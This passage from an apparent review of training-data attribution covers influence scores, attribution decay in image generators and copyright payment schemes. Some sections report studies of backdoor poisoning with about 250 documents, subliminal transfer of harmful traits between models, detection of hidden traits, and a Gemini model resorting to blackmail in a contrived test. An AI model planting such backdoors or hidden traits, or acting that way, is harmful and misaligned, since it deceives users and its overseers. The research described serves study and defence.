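With λ = 1, training raises the probability of ordinary tokens as usual and lowers that of the selected ones.

To measure toxicity, they generated 25 completions for each prompt and had a classifier score them from 0 to 1. The table shows the highest score per prompt, averaged over all prompts, and the share of prompts with at least one completion scoring 0.5 or more. The two filtering methods replaced the removed documents with clean text.

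| Training of the 160-million-parameter model | Average highest toxicity | Prompts with a toxic completion | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.557 | 56.0% | 25.84 |
| Remove documents with banned words | 0.413 | 39.0% | 25.63 |
| Remove documents the classifier flags | 0.339 | 30.4% | 25.63 |
| Penalise tokens selected by influence | 0.101 | 5.4% | 26.77 |

The token method worked much better than deleting documents, but this doesn't show that the selected tokens caused most of the original toxicity. Penalising a word can make it less probable than if the corpus had never contained it. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the penalty and not from the choice of tokens. Deleting the same tokens would be a better test of the attribution.

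Removing the documents the classifier flagged lowered the average highest toxicity by 39% without raising perplexity, so deleting the right whole documents can reduce toxicity. The comparison somewhat favours the classifier, because the same program chose the documents and scored the results. Still, measuring each document's toxicity directly worked better than using influence scores for whole documents.

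In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin and colleagues interpret the failed deletion as a mismatch between the unit scored and the unit that matters. They also note that tokens selected with the smallest model worked for larger ones, up to a billion parameters. This suggests that the selection captures something about the text that doesn't depend on a particular model, although all these models trained on the same corpus. The selection is large, at 2% of a billion tokens, or 20 million.

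Attribution may not be necessary for choosing which tokens to filter. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter tokens during pretraining with classifiers that use a small fraction of the pretraining compute. They find that label errors make the filtering less effective.

### Adding up scores over regions of the corpus

Researchers can also attribute behaviour to groups of documents instead of single documents. If the errors in 10,000 document scores are independent, averaging the scores reduces the error by a factor of 100. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Capability Provenance in Language Models* because they considered single-document scores too noisy to interpret.

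Matlin and colleagues wanted to know which text supports social reasoning in OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model from Ai2. An existing labelling scheme, WebOrganizer, sorts documents into 24 topics and 24 formats, giving 576 groups. They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each group, 5.68 million in all, scored them with TrackStar and calculated each group's average score.

They did this for four tests. SocialIQA covers everyday social situations, ARC-Challenge requires reasoning about science, and two parts of MMLU test knowledge of the social sciences and of science and technology. Across the 576 groups, the average scores for the last three tests correlated strongly with each other (0.76 to 0.86) but only weakly with those for SocialIQA (0.06 to 0.22). Technical documentation had high scores for these three, while literature, customer support and question-and-answer forums had higher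 scores for SocialIQA.

Matlin and colleagues tested the scores with unlearning, which adjusts a finished model so that it predicts chosen documents less well. Within each topic, they had the model unlearn the highest-scoring documents and, separately, random documents. HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), the study's data page, lists 200 high-scoring documents and 1,000 random ones. The next table shows how much more accuracy the model lost after unlearning the high-scoring documents than after unlearning the random ones. It also lists the standardised score of one unusual group, customer-support text about literature.

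| Test | Score of literature and customer support | Extra loss from unlearning (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | +16.0 | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU, science and technology | −5.75 | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU, social sciences | −7.31 | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −1.92 | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

Only SocialIQA shows a clear effect in the expected direction. For ARC-Challenge, unlearning the random documents did slightly more damage.

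Both sets of documents in the experiment also came from the same topic, so the SocialIQA result shows that a document's score contains information beyond its topic. It doesn't show that, in the map of 576 groups, those with high averages matter more than those with low ones. Testing that would require deleting whole groups of each type and retraining, or at least unlearning equal samples from them.

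Unlearning is also an imperfect substitute for retraining. Matlin and colleagues note in their position paper that suppressed knowledge can return when a model trains on independent facts, and that unlearning can damage related knowledge. A drop in accuracy after unlearning therefore doesn't show how the model would have performed if it had never been trained on the documents.

A group's average influence estimates the effect of adding one more document of that type, not how much the whole group contributed to the model. The sample takes roughly the same number of documents from each group, but some groups in the full corpus are over 100,000 times as large as others. Suppose a group of 1,000 documents has an average influence of 10, and a group of 100 million has an average of 0.1. The smaller group's total influence is 10,000, while the larger group's is 10 million.

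Multiplying the average score by the group's size gives a total, but this total can misstate the effect of deleting the group because documents' effects often aren't additive, as with the fifty documents about Marie Curie's birthplace. An average can also hide opposing effects. If half the documents in a group score +2 and half score −2, the group averages zero, just as a group of irrelevant documents would.

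Matlin and colleagues repeated the study with two other open models, each trained on a different corpus. Unlearning was again selective, but the influential groups were different. The connection between customer-support text and social reasoning may therefore be specific to OLMo 3 and its corpus. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) likewise warns against treating the results as a recipe, such as adding more literature.

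### Replacing documents with others of the same type

Deleting high-scoring documents removes those particular documents and also makes any property they share rarer in the corpus. An experiment can separate these two effects by replacing the documents with others that share the property. If the behaviour then stays the same, it did not depend on those particular documents.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, ran similar experiments on induction heads, components of a transformer that continue repetitions. If the text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B.

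They replaced the model's output in the influence formula with a measure of how strongly a head does this, and counted only the head's own parameters. They applied the method to Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They scored every text sample from the stretch of training in which the heads appear, then repeated that stretch with up to 10% of the samples deleted or duplicated.

Deleting the highest-scoring samples delayed the heads, duplicating them made the heads appear sooner, and doing either with random samples had no such effect. But the heads eventually reached about the same strength in every case. Chen and colleagues conclude that the final strength is a "collective property" of the training data and that the high-scoring samples mainly affect how quickly the heads form. Many of these samples were highly repetitive, such as markup code, database rows and meaningless strings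 like "AczgAczgAczg".

In one run, they removed a random 95% of the samples in the stretch from training, and the heads still grew stronger. This fits their conclusion, because the random 5% that remained would contain about the same share of repetitive text as before.

They also replaced the high-scoring samples from one stretch of 100 steps with high-scoring samples from earlier or later stretches. All of these replacements worked clearly better than random text, so the heads didn't depend on particular samples that happened to come up at the right moment.

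Finally, they tried artificial text. A language model described the patterns in the 2,000 highest-scoring samples and wrote programs to generate new text with the same patterns. Adding this text raised the strength of the heads at the end of the stretch by 10% to 16%, depending on model size. For the largest model, patterns from the smallest model's top samples produced a gain of 9.8%, compared with 2.6% for patterns from its own.

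None of the artificial text came from the corpus, so its effect must come from the patterns it shares with the original samples. This is good evidence for a statistical explanation, in which the amount of repetitive text determines how quickly induction heads form. But the experiments changed only one stretch of training, so they don't show whether the heads would form at all in a corpus without repetitive text. The models in these experiments were also small. Chen and colleagues scored training samples for two OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, but did not retrain them.

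For induction heads, document scores led researchers to a statistical explanation that they could test without the original documents. A list of the top-scoring samples would be a poor explanation on its own, because other samples have the same effect. The scores were still useful, because few people would have guessed that meaningless strings help a model learn to continue repetitions.

The grammar results may have a similar explanation. The sentences that Dai and colleagues selected tend to share structure with the pattern, and the set is far too large to read. But nobody has replaced them with other sentences of the same structure, so something more specific about them may matter.

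Document-level attribution suits facts better than it suits induction heads. Repetitive text from almost any source can strengthen an induction head, but a model can learn that Warsaw is in Poland only from text that connects the two in some way. This text can be a small part of the corpus, though some of it may name only Warsaw or only Poland. Many of its sentences probably have the same effect on the model. If so, attribution has to identify a set of sentences, and ranking them adds little.

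## Behaviours that survive deletion and behaviours that a few documents create

Deleting any one training example, or everything by any one creator, hardly changes some outputs, but 250 documents in a corpus of 260 billion tokens are enough to create other behaviours.

The most direct evidence for the first extreme comes from image generators. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) studied diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from corrupted images and make new pictures by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They measured how much a generated picture would change if one image, or all of one artist's work, had been missing from the training data.

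### A model with removable parts

Answering this by retraining would take a new model for every image. Dai and Gifford instead built what they call a diffusion ensemble, whose components each train separately on a different selection of the images. The ensemble averages its components' predictions at every step. Switching off all the components that trained on an image removes all of its influence, because the remaining components never saw it.

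The selections have to overlap so that removing one image never removes another. Suppose six images each go to a different pair of four components: 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, 2 and 4, or 3 and 4. Removing the first image switches off components 1 and 2. The other five images each also went to component 3 or 4, so the model keeps some influence from all of them.

The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of components. With 22 components and each image in half of them, there are 705,432 combinations, more than enough for the largest collection in the study. Most of the ensembles in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), an earlier version of the work, had 22 components.

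For each generated picture, Dai and Gifford removed one training image at a time and generated the picture again from the same noise. The picture's counterfactual radius is the largest distance between the original and any new version. If the radius is close to zero, no single training image made much difference. They measured distance pixel by pixel and with OpenCLIP, a network that compares what images depict.

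### Attribution decay

Across 24 ensembles trained on 256 to 162,770 images, the average radius shrank as the training set grew, roughly following a power law. Dai and Gifford call this attribution decay. The power law fit pixel distances well (R² = 0.85) and distances in content less closely (R² = 0.59).

The radius also shrank when they removed all the pictures of one person or all the works of one artist. The evidence on artists is thinner because it comes from just two ensembles trained on different collections. According to the earlier version, one collection had 1,336 works by 744 artists and the other had 50,000 works by 2,108 artists. An average artist therefore made up a smaller share of the larger collection.

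Switching off half the ensemble's components changes the model in other ways too, but that should make the radius larger, if anything. Averaging is a more serious concern because it could dampen the effect of any one image and so produce the decay. Dai and Gifford therefore also trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models on small sets of handwritten digits, leaving out one image at a time. The radius again fell when the training set grew from 256 to 1,024 images, so the ensemble can't be the only cause, though nobody could run the same check on 162,770 images.

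Removing one image also changes a larger collection less, which might explain the decay by itself. To test this, they divided the digits at random into 96 parts and removed one part at a time, so that the share removed stayed constant. The radius still shrank as the collection grew.

The counting model behaves the same way. If 70% of 960 documents say "blue", removing a random 96th of them typically shifts that share by about 0.0015. With 96,000 documents, the shift is only 0.00015. A large random part has nearly the same proportions as the rest, so removing it changes little. An artist's work is not a random part of a collection, so this reasoning may not apply to artists.

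A radius of exactly zero is practically impossible when pixels can take any value, so Dai and Gifford trained an ensemble on digits in pure black and white. Each removal took out a random group of about 316 training images. Of 3,731 pictures, 14 had a radius of zero, meaning that no removal changed any of their pixels.

Attribution by resemblance also became less reliable as the training set grew. For a model trained on 1,336 artworks, the closest match to one of its pictures was a 15th-century painting that may be by Robert Campin, and removing Campin's works from the training data changed the picture considerably. For a model trained on 50,000 artworks, the closest match to one of its pictures was a landscape by Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's works left the picture largely unchanged.

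These results concern one image, person or artist at a time. They do not rule out that a larger group, such as all landscapes of a certain period, determines a picture, or that a model copies a training image in particular cases. Dai and Gifford cite earlier work in which models trained on about a billion images still produced near-copies of training images, at a rate of around one in a million. Their own largest training set was about 6,000 times smaller.

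*When AI art has no author* (2026), MIT's account of the study, calls it an open question whether attribution decays in the same way for large language models. Dai and Gifford think other kinds of model probably show the same decay, because they conjecture that the features a model needs are spread redundantly over its training set, and that redundancy is a property of the data rather than the model. Text is certainly redundant, and Grosse and colleagues found no passage with a large influence on the responses they plotted. But they estimated influence, and for only part of a corpus, whereas Dai and Gifford removed the data.

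### Traits carried by lists of numbers

In subliminal learning, first reported in 2025, the training text has no visible connection with the behaviour it produces. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a liking for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that broke the format and fine-tuned a "student" model on the remaining sequences. The teacher and student had both started as copies of the same model. When asked for its favourite animal, the student said "owl" 12% of the time before training on the numbers and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

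Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the trait showed no such shift. A teacher that tended to give harmful responses also passed this tendency on to its student. About 10% of the student's answers to neutral questions were harmful, roughly ten times the rate for control students, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or worked through school mathematics problems.

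The transfer depended on the two models being related. Numbers from one type of model generally had no effect on another, except between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share the same starting parameters. Putting the numbers in the student's prompt, without training on them, also had no effect. So the numbers do not contain a message about owls that any capable reader could decode.

Cloud and colleagues prove that a weak version of the effect should be expected in any neural network. For a squared-error penalty, the argument takes a few lines. Teacher and student start from the same parameters, and the teacher takes a small training step Δ_T that lowers some penalty L, for instance by making "owl" more probable. On any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about JΔ_T, where J contains the rate at which each output changes with each parameter. If the student takes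 a small step to reduce the squared difference, that step is Δ_S = αJᵀJΔ_T for some positive α. Multiplying the two steps gives

Δ_T · Δ_S = α |JΔ_T|² ≥ 0

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's. Unless the product is zero, which is rare, the step also lowers L, even if the input was a list of numbers. If the student starts from different parameters, its J is different and the argument fails. The theorem covers only one small step and doesn't predict how strong the effect will be.

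Later studies disagree about how general subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) cites two other studies in which the effect appeared brittle. Cloud and colleagues also found it less consistent in open models, where preferences for some animals did not transfer at all. Their work clearly shows that traits can pass through unrelated text, but it is weak evidence about how often this happens in ordinary training.

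### A few tokens in each of thousands of texts

Within each sequence, most of the signal may come from a few tokens. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes an earlier finding about "divergence tokens", the rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens. Leaving these positions out of training mostly removed the transfer of traits. The paper also describes earlier work that may explain how a number could be linked to an animal. In one model, raising the probability of "owl" also raised that of "087", and putting "087" in the prompt could make the model favour owls.

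*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured the concentration directly by comparing each token's probability under instructions that expressed the trait with its probability under neutral instructions. In 7,288 sequences from a teacher that liked owls, the five tokens with the largest differences accounted for an average of 67% of the sequence's total difference. In 7,404 sequences from a teacher with a harmful trait, they accounted for 71%. These figures describe the teacher's text, and the evidence that such tokens affect the student comes from the experiments that left them out.

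The 36,440 tokens, five in each of 7,288 sequences, are spread over the entire dataset, so it would be wrong to attribute the behaviour to a few documents. A method that scores tokens could show where the signal lies in each sequence, but ranking whole sequences would probably find many that have the same effect.

### Filtering out the obvious examples

Traits can also survive when developers remove the training examples that show them most clearly. Google DeepMind's *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail*, an informal research update from June 2026, studied this in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from example answers. The traits included date confusion, in which Gemini expresses doubt that the year is 2026, and a tendency to resort to blackmail in a highly contrived test.

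The researchers trained a pretrained-only version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's fine-tuning data. When the example answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the trained model showed both traits. When they came from OLMo 3's original data, or from two other companies' models, the traits largely disappeared. The prompts were the same each time, so the answers must have caused the difference.

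The researchers then looked for the answers responsible. They identified 734 prompts for date confusion, where an answer mentioned a date, and 540 for blackmail, where an answer involved role play. Using OLMo's answers for just these prompts removed the corresponding trait, and using Gemini's produced it. But when the researchers dropped these prompts and kept Gemini's answers to the others, the trait hardly changed.

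A removal test would therefore have attributed almost none of the trait to these examples, while a replacement test would have identified them as its cause. Some of this difference is expected, because a replacement removes support for one answer and adds it to another. In the toy corpus, deleting 70 of the 700 "blue" documents lowers the probability of "blue" from 0.7 to 0.677, but changing them to "green" lowers it to 0.63, a drop about three times as large.

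This arithmetic can't fully explain why dropping the examples had almost no effect. Google DeepMind suggests that similar behaviour elsewhere in the data "leaks in", perhaps because many of Gemini's other answers show a milder form of the trait or suggest the same kind of character. Subliminal learning is a less likely explanation, since the teacher and student had different starting parameters. When the researchers mixed the two sets of answers at random, date confusion rose smoothly with the proportion that came from Gemini, as expected if the behaviour depends on that proportion.

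### Finding a hidden trait in the gradients

If every document carries only a faint trace of a trait, researchers can look for what the documents have in common. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* gives a reason this might work. A steering vector is a list of numbers that, when added to a model's internal signals, pushes its behaviour in a certain direction. The student's gradients on text from a teacher steered this way had a small but consistent component in the same direction.

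Averaging over many documents can reveal a weak, consistent component that is easy to miss in one. Suppose the trait shifts each document's gradient by 0.05 in the same direction, while unrelated variation has a standard deviation of 1. This shift is too small to detect in a single document. In the average of 10,000 independent documents, the shift is still 0.05, but the standard deviation of the unrelated variation falls to 0.01, a fifth of the shift.

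In *GhostBusters* (November 2026), Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested a method of this general kind, called GradDiff, on existing sets of answers from teacher models with and without a hidden trait. They report that GradDiff can identify the trait without being told what to look for. They note that simpler methods, such as asking a language model to judge the documents, can work well when a behaviour is obvious from the text, but work much less well when the signal is subtle and spread over the dataset.

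The test data came with a clean version for comparison. A developer who suspects a hidden trait in an ordinary corpus has no clean version, so the result shows that gradients can contain the information, but not that anyone could extract it from a web corpus.

### Text that a model repeats word for word

Verbatim memorisation usually depends on repetition, even though a long word-for-word copy seems to come from a single document. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the passages that a model could continue for thousands of tokens had appeared 128 times in training.

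Ordinary corpora contain plenty of repeated text. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, compared the outputs of three open models with the models' full training data. In each test, they gave a model the first 50 tokens of a training document, an ordinary sentence from elsewhere, a single common word, or nothing.

When models were prompted with ordinary sentences, at most 0.03% of their outputs were at least 50 tokens long and occurred in full in a training document. When they were prompted with the beginnings of training documents, the share was between 0.14% and 0.52%. In three of the four combinations of model and corpus, models given a single word or no prompt repeated at least roughly as much training text as those given the beginning of a document. Most of this text consisted of licences, code and templates that occur many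 times in the corpus.

A common licence is a single text, but it may appear in millions of documents. Deleting one copy would hardly affect a model's ability to recite it, just as one stock-option notice mattered little in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Deleting every copy would probably reduce that ability.

Some text does depend on a single document. The news item in capital letters from the same study is one example, though repeated passes over the data probably helped even there.

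### Two hundred and fifty documents

A few documents can create a behaviour if nothing else in the corpus bears on it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors, behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models more text, as developers usually do.

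Souly and colleagues found that the success of a backdoor attack depended on the number of documents the attacker controlled, rather than their percentage of the corpus. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage, which would make large models harder to attack. A backdoor that made models produce gibberish worked at every model size tested with 250 documents, and did not work with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. In fine-tuning, with a different backdoor, the number of examples also mattered more than their percentage.

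The counting model helps explain why the size of the corpus makes so little difference. If a trigger occurs only in the 250 documents, the trigger and its continuation both have a count of 250, whether the rest of the corpus has a million documents or a billion. A counting model would need only one document, but a neural network learns the pattern through repeated small adjustments, which may be why 100 documents were too few.

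The data attribution hypothesis holds for this backdoor, though a leave-one-out test might miss the documents that caused it, as with the fifty about Marie Curie's birthplace. The backdoor is also less permanent than the training set alone would suggest. When Souly and colleagues took a model with a different backdoor and continued training it on clean text, that backdoor slowly weakened.

### Rare phrases and competing text

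The same 250 documents can have very different effects in a counting model, depending on what else follows their phrase in the rest of the training data. The next table shows the probability of the continuation those documents give the phrase, before and after deleting all 250.

| Other documents with the same continuation | Documents with a different one | Probability before | Probability after |
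|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.96 | 0 |
| 250 | 10 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 700,000 | 300,000 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 0.00025 | 0 |

In the first row, the phrase is rare and nothing else supports the continuation, so the 250 documents alone determine it. This resembles a backdoor, or a fact that few pages state. In the second row, the phrase is still rare, but another 250 documents support the same continuation and can sustain it if the first 250 are deleted. The third row is the blue-and-green case on a larger scale. In the last row, only the 250 documents support their continuation, but a million others support competing ones, so the 250 never have much effect. Documents without substitutes are therefore influential only if the phrase is also rare enough for them to outweigh the competing documents.

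In a neural network, different documents can support the same behaviour without containing the same words. Gemini's other answers apparently did this for date confusion, and the number lists support a liking for owls without mentioning any animal. This makes redundancy hard to judge by reading or searching a corpus, because the only documents that mention a topic may have many substitutes that affect the model in the same way, or none.

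Competing text can also strengthen a behaviour. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained small models on examples that linked an unwanted trait to a distinctive feature of the prompt. In one experiment, a model trained only on these examples gave harmful responses about 7% of the time, much like an untrained model. When the researchers added clean examples without the feature, so that the original examples made up only a fifth of the data, the rate rose to 16% for prompts that had the feature.

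They explain this with a simple regression model. If every example contains the feature, nothing in the data links the trait to the feature rather than to the task in general. The clean examples show the task without the trait, so the feature becomes the better predictor of the trait. Removing either the tainted or the clean examples would presumably remove the effect, because the behaviour depends on the contrast between them. An audit that examined either group separately could find nothing wrong.

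## What each kind of attribution can explain, and to whom

Developers, safety auditors and copyright owners all want to know where a model's output came from, but for different purposes. Those purposes determine whether a passage, a list of documents or a statistic is useful to them.

### One wrong answer, explained three ways

Suppose an early version of OLMo 2 says that France is larger than Brazil. A verbatim search finds the words "France is the larger country" on a travel page, and an influence function returns twenty pages, headed by a French geography lesson. These two results are invented, but the statistical explanation is real. The corpus mentions France more often than Brazil, and Chan and colleagues found that models early in training tend to pick the more common name.

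| Explanation | Claim | What would refute it | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched passage | The words occur in the corpus | The words are not on the page | Read the page and check what it supports |
| Ranked list | "France" would become less probable if these pages counted for less | Retraining without the twenty pages has no more effect than retraining without twenty random ones | Correct or delete the pages |
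| Corpus statistic | The model picks the country that the corpus mentions more often | The answer depends on the order of the names, or other pairs don't follow the counts | Predict other errors, or change the proportions |

Matches are the easiest of these explanations to check, but they explain the least. The travel page does match, but it compares France with Spain, so the match has no bearing on Brazil.

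Retraining is a harsh test of the ranked list because influence scores approximate an edit to the finished model rather than a new training run. With only twenty pages, random variation in training could also hide a real effect.

The statistic can be tested in many more ways because it covers every pair of countries. If it explains the model's answer, the model should also say "France" when asked which country is *smaller*, this time correctly. A model that had learned a false fact about the two areas would say "Brazil".

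All three explanations can be true at once. The geography lesson is one of the many pages that make France a common name, and it may also have a slight effect of its own.

### Five questions about the evidence

In their position paper on pretraining, Matlin and colleagues set out a "ladder" of five questions about attribution, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Question | Evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
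|---|---|---|
| Which data contributed? | Attribution scores for a stated behaviour and a stated change to the data | Whether the same data would help in later training |
| What might explain the contribution? | Shared content, wording or structure, weighed against rival explanations | Whether the model depends on the pattern that people noticed |
| Does the relationship predict new cases? | Predictions tested on evidence that played no part in forming them | Whether changing the data would have the predicted effect |
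| Does changing the data help? | A comparison that isolates the change and checks for side effects | Whether the reason for the change was right, and whether it works elsewhere |
| How does the data shape the model's computation? | A separately tested account of data, internal signals and behaviour | Which data would be best for future training |

Researchers can answer the questions in any order. A change to the data can work before anyone understands why, and its success doesn't prove the explanation that inspired it.

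Most statistical explanations start at the second question, with a property of the text that might account for a behaviour. Chan and colleagues studied the frequency of country names. They addressed the third question by checking larger models, and the fourth by evening out how often the names appeared and retraining, although that also changed the subject matter of the text. Few explanations get as far as the fifth question. *Bigram Subnetworks* comes close for pairs of neighbouring tokens, because it identifies the parameters a model uses to predict the second token from the first.

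### Choosing a statistic after the fact

The main weakness of statistical explanations is that researchers can compute endless statistics from a corpus, and some will match any behaviour. Suppose a researcher scores a model on 50 questions and compares the scores with 1,000 unrelated statistics. By chance, the best of these will typically have a correlation of about 0.46 with the scores, so it appears to explain a fifth of the variation. On 50 new questions, the same statistic has less than one chance in a thousand of doing as well.

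Few people test 1,000 statistics on purpose, but someone who counts co-occurrences can test many by accident, because each combination of how near the names must be, which spellings to include and whether to count sentences or documents gives a different statistic. Nguyen runs the same risk by choosing among 378 rules after seeing each prediction. Izzo's comparison avoids the problem because the training penalty determines in advance which ratios to compare.

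Ranked lists have a similar weakness once someone summarises them. Matlin and colleagues note that a document's score might come from its structure, its source or the words it shares with the query. A summary such as "customer-support text" is therefore only a guess about which shared feature of the top documents affects the model.

Testing on new cases removes most of the risk of a chance match, provided the researcher chooses the statistic beforehand, but it doesn't remove confounding. Countries with large economies also get more mentions, so either economy size or mention count might predict a model's answers about untested countries. Only an experiment that changes one and holds the other constant can separate their effects. A failed prediction can also be ambiguous, because either the hypothesis or the influence estimate behind it may be wrong. Matlin and colleagues suggest retraining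 small models to find out which.

All of this requires a corpus to count, and commercial developers seldom disclose theirs. This limits statistical explanations less than it limits document lists, because counts differ little between large web corpora. An outsider can use an open corpus to guess which facts a closed model is likely to get wrong, but can't say which documents the model read, or change them and retrain. An open web corpus also reveals nothing about private fine-tuning data, which can determine answers such as what year a model says it is.

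### A developer deciding what to change

Past influence is a poor guide for a developer choosing data for the next stage of training. Text that helped a model learn something may add little once the model has learned it, while other text becomes useful only after the model has learned the prerequisites. Matlin and colleagues therefore define the value of a data change relative to the current state of the model, the rest of the mixture and the remaining training budget. In experiments they cite, quality-filtered text helps at first, but there is less of it, and once the model has trained on it too many times, unfiltered text gives better results.

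One proposal is to use attribution to identify properties of training documents rather than to rank the documents. A ranking covers only scored documents, but a property, such as the repetitiveness that speeds up the formation of induction heads, can guide the choice among unscored ones.

Matlin and colleagues report no new experiments, but they describe a test that could prove them wrong. A researcher would extract a property from one set of documents (10 billion tokens in their example) and use it to select text from a separate set of 20 billion. Selection methods that need less computation, such as classifiers, would be given the same total, including the computation used for attribution. If the property doesn't lead to a better model than those methods do, the case for steering pretraining by attribution fails. The toxicity study doesn't settle this question.

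### A safety auditor looking for a source

An auditor starts with a bad output and wants to know where it came from. Defenders of influence functions argue that influence scores can lead the auditor to particular documents, such as the propaganda behind a distorted account of a massacre. A developer could then remove the cause, whereas further training might only hide the behaviour. The argument is most convincing when few documents affect the behaviour, as with leaked test questions that inflate a model's score or the 250 documents that create a backdoor.

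The argument is weaker when many other training examples can produce the same behaviour. When Google DeepMind dropped the training examples that most obviously involved dates, Gemini's confusion about the year hardly changed. An auditor who found those examples would have found a real source of the confusion, but would be wrong to declare the model fixed after deleting them.

A model's behaviour can result from a gap in its training data. For example, it may invent details of a massacre because its corpus barely covers the event. A count of the documents that mention the event can show this gap, but a list of documents ranked by influence can't, because it will always put some documents at the top, even when none of them caused the behaviour.

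Auditors also have to consider who else could use their findings. Matlin and colleagues warn that a map of which data supports which ability could help an attacker decide what to poison.

### Whether attribution decay weakens a copyright claim

Copyright owners usually want credit, payment or both. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, observe that a blanket licence, which covers a whole collection for one fee, can meet some financial aims without tracing individual outputs. But writers can't build a reputation as experts unless readers learn which ideas are theirs.

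Credit and royalties both assume that particular people contributed to an output. In image generators, attribution decay undermines that assumption. It may also affect infringement claims, which involve showing access to the original work. Dai and Gifford suggest that if a picture stays the same without that work in the training data, this appears to refute access. A company could keep generating pictures until one had a very small counterfactual radius, and release only that one. In MIT's account, Gifford presents this as something the industry ought to do to show that its pictures don't derive from individual people's work. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, concludes in the same account that courts will need other ways to assess copying.

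The main objection to the experiment is that removing a file doesn't remove the work, which survives in reproductions, crops and descriptions. Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources*, a commentary from the image-licensing trade, raises it, and Dai accepts much the same point in Yavuz (2026), *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*. He says a model trained without any of David Hockney's paintings might still produce something like *A Bigger Splash* from parodies and other traces. Such a picture would owe a great deal to Hockney, but the removal test would not attribute it to him.

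The test also measures the effect of one artist at a time, so it can miss a large joint effect. Dai himself told Yavuz that the model wouldn't exist without all the artworks. Attribution decay makes it hard to say which artist a picture depends on, but it doesn't show that the picture depends on none of them. Yavuz adds that a company may still be liable for how it trained its model, regardless of any particular output.

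Kaptur advises image owners to argue from market harm instead, since the volume of generated pictures may destroy licensing income whether or not anyone can trace them. In June 2025, two US judges disagreed about this argument. Judge Alsup rejected it in a case against Anthropic. Judge Chhabria wrote in a case against Meta that it would often be decisive, but ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs hadn't made it properly. Kaptur also argues that the records needed for payment have to exist before training, because nobody can recover them from the finished model.

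### Paying by attribution score

Suppose that attribution works to some extent. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, calculate how far payments to musicians should depend on it. Their contracts combine a fixed fee with a royalty on the revenue that the scores assign to a musician's catalogue. The royalty rate is

ρ = *I*/α, limited to the range from 0 to 1, where *I* = Cov(measured, true)/Var(measured)

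Here α is the musician's risk aversion, and *I* is how well the measured contribution tracks the true one. With perfect measurement, *I* is 1. If random noise varies as much as the true contribution, *I* is ½ and the royalty rate halves. As the noise grows, the contract approaches a fixed fee. The formula assumes that matching pay to contribution is a goal in itself. In this model, a platform that cared only about profit would always offer a fixed fee, because it would have to compensate musicians for the risk of an uncertain royalty.

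To measure *I*, Zhang and colleagues compared attribution scores with the effect of leaving out one catalogue at a time. On an audio generator with 22 catalogues, *I* was negative for six creators with EK-FAC and for three with another method. For these creators, a higher score went with a lower true contribution. Fixed fees were best for nearly everyone. Two methods could also rank creators similarly but assign scores that differed by orders of magnitude, which matters when the scores determine payments.

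A company could also lower its payments through ordinary training. Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026), in *FU-AUTHOR*, trained a small language model on 20 popular out-of-copyright books and treated 15 of them as if their authors were owed money. For each generated token they checked, they split the payment equally among the 1,000 highest-scoring training examples. At first the 15 authors received 72 cents of every dollar, close to the 75 cents they would get from an equal split by book.

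Keating and colleagues then trained the model further on the 15 books while making it unlearn the other five. Gradients shrink on text a model has learned well and grow on text it is forgetting, so the scores moved towards the five free books. The book authors' income fell by 62.5% under TRAK and by 16.7% under LoGra, another gradient-based method.

It is less clear whether the model still drew as much on the authors' work. A language model acting as judge matched the model's output to the right book 82% of the time, up from 67%. But the model's accuracy at predicting unseen text from the 15 books fell from 68% to 48%. Milder versions of the attack reduced accuracy less but also saved less in royalties.

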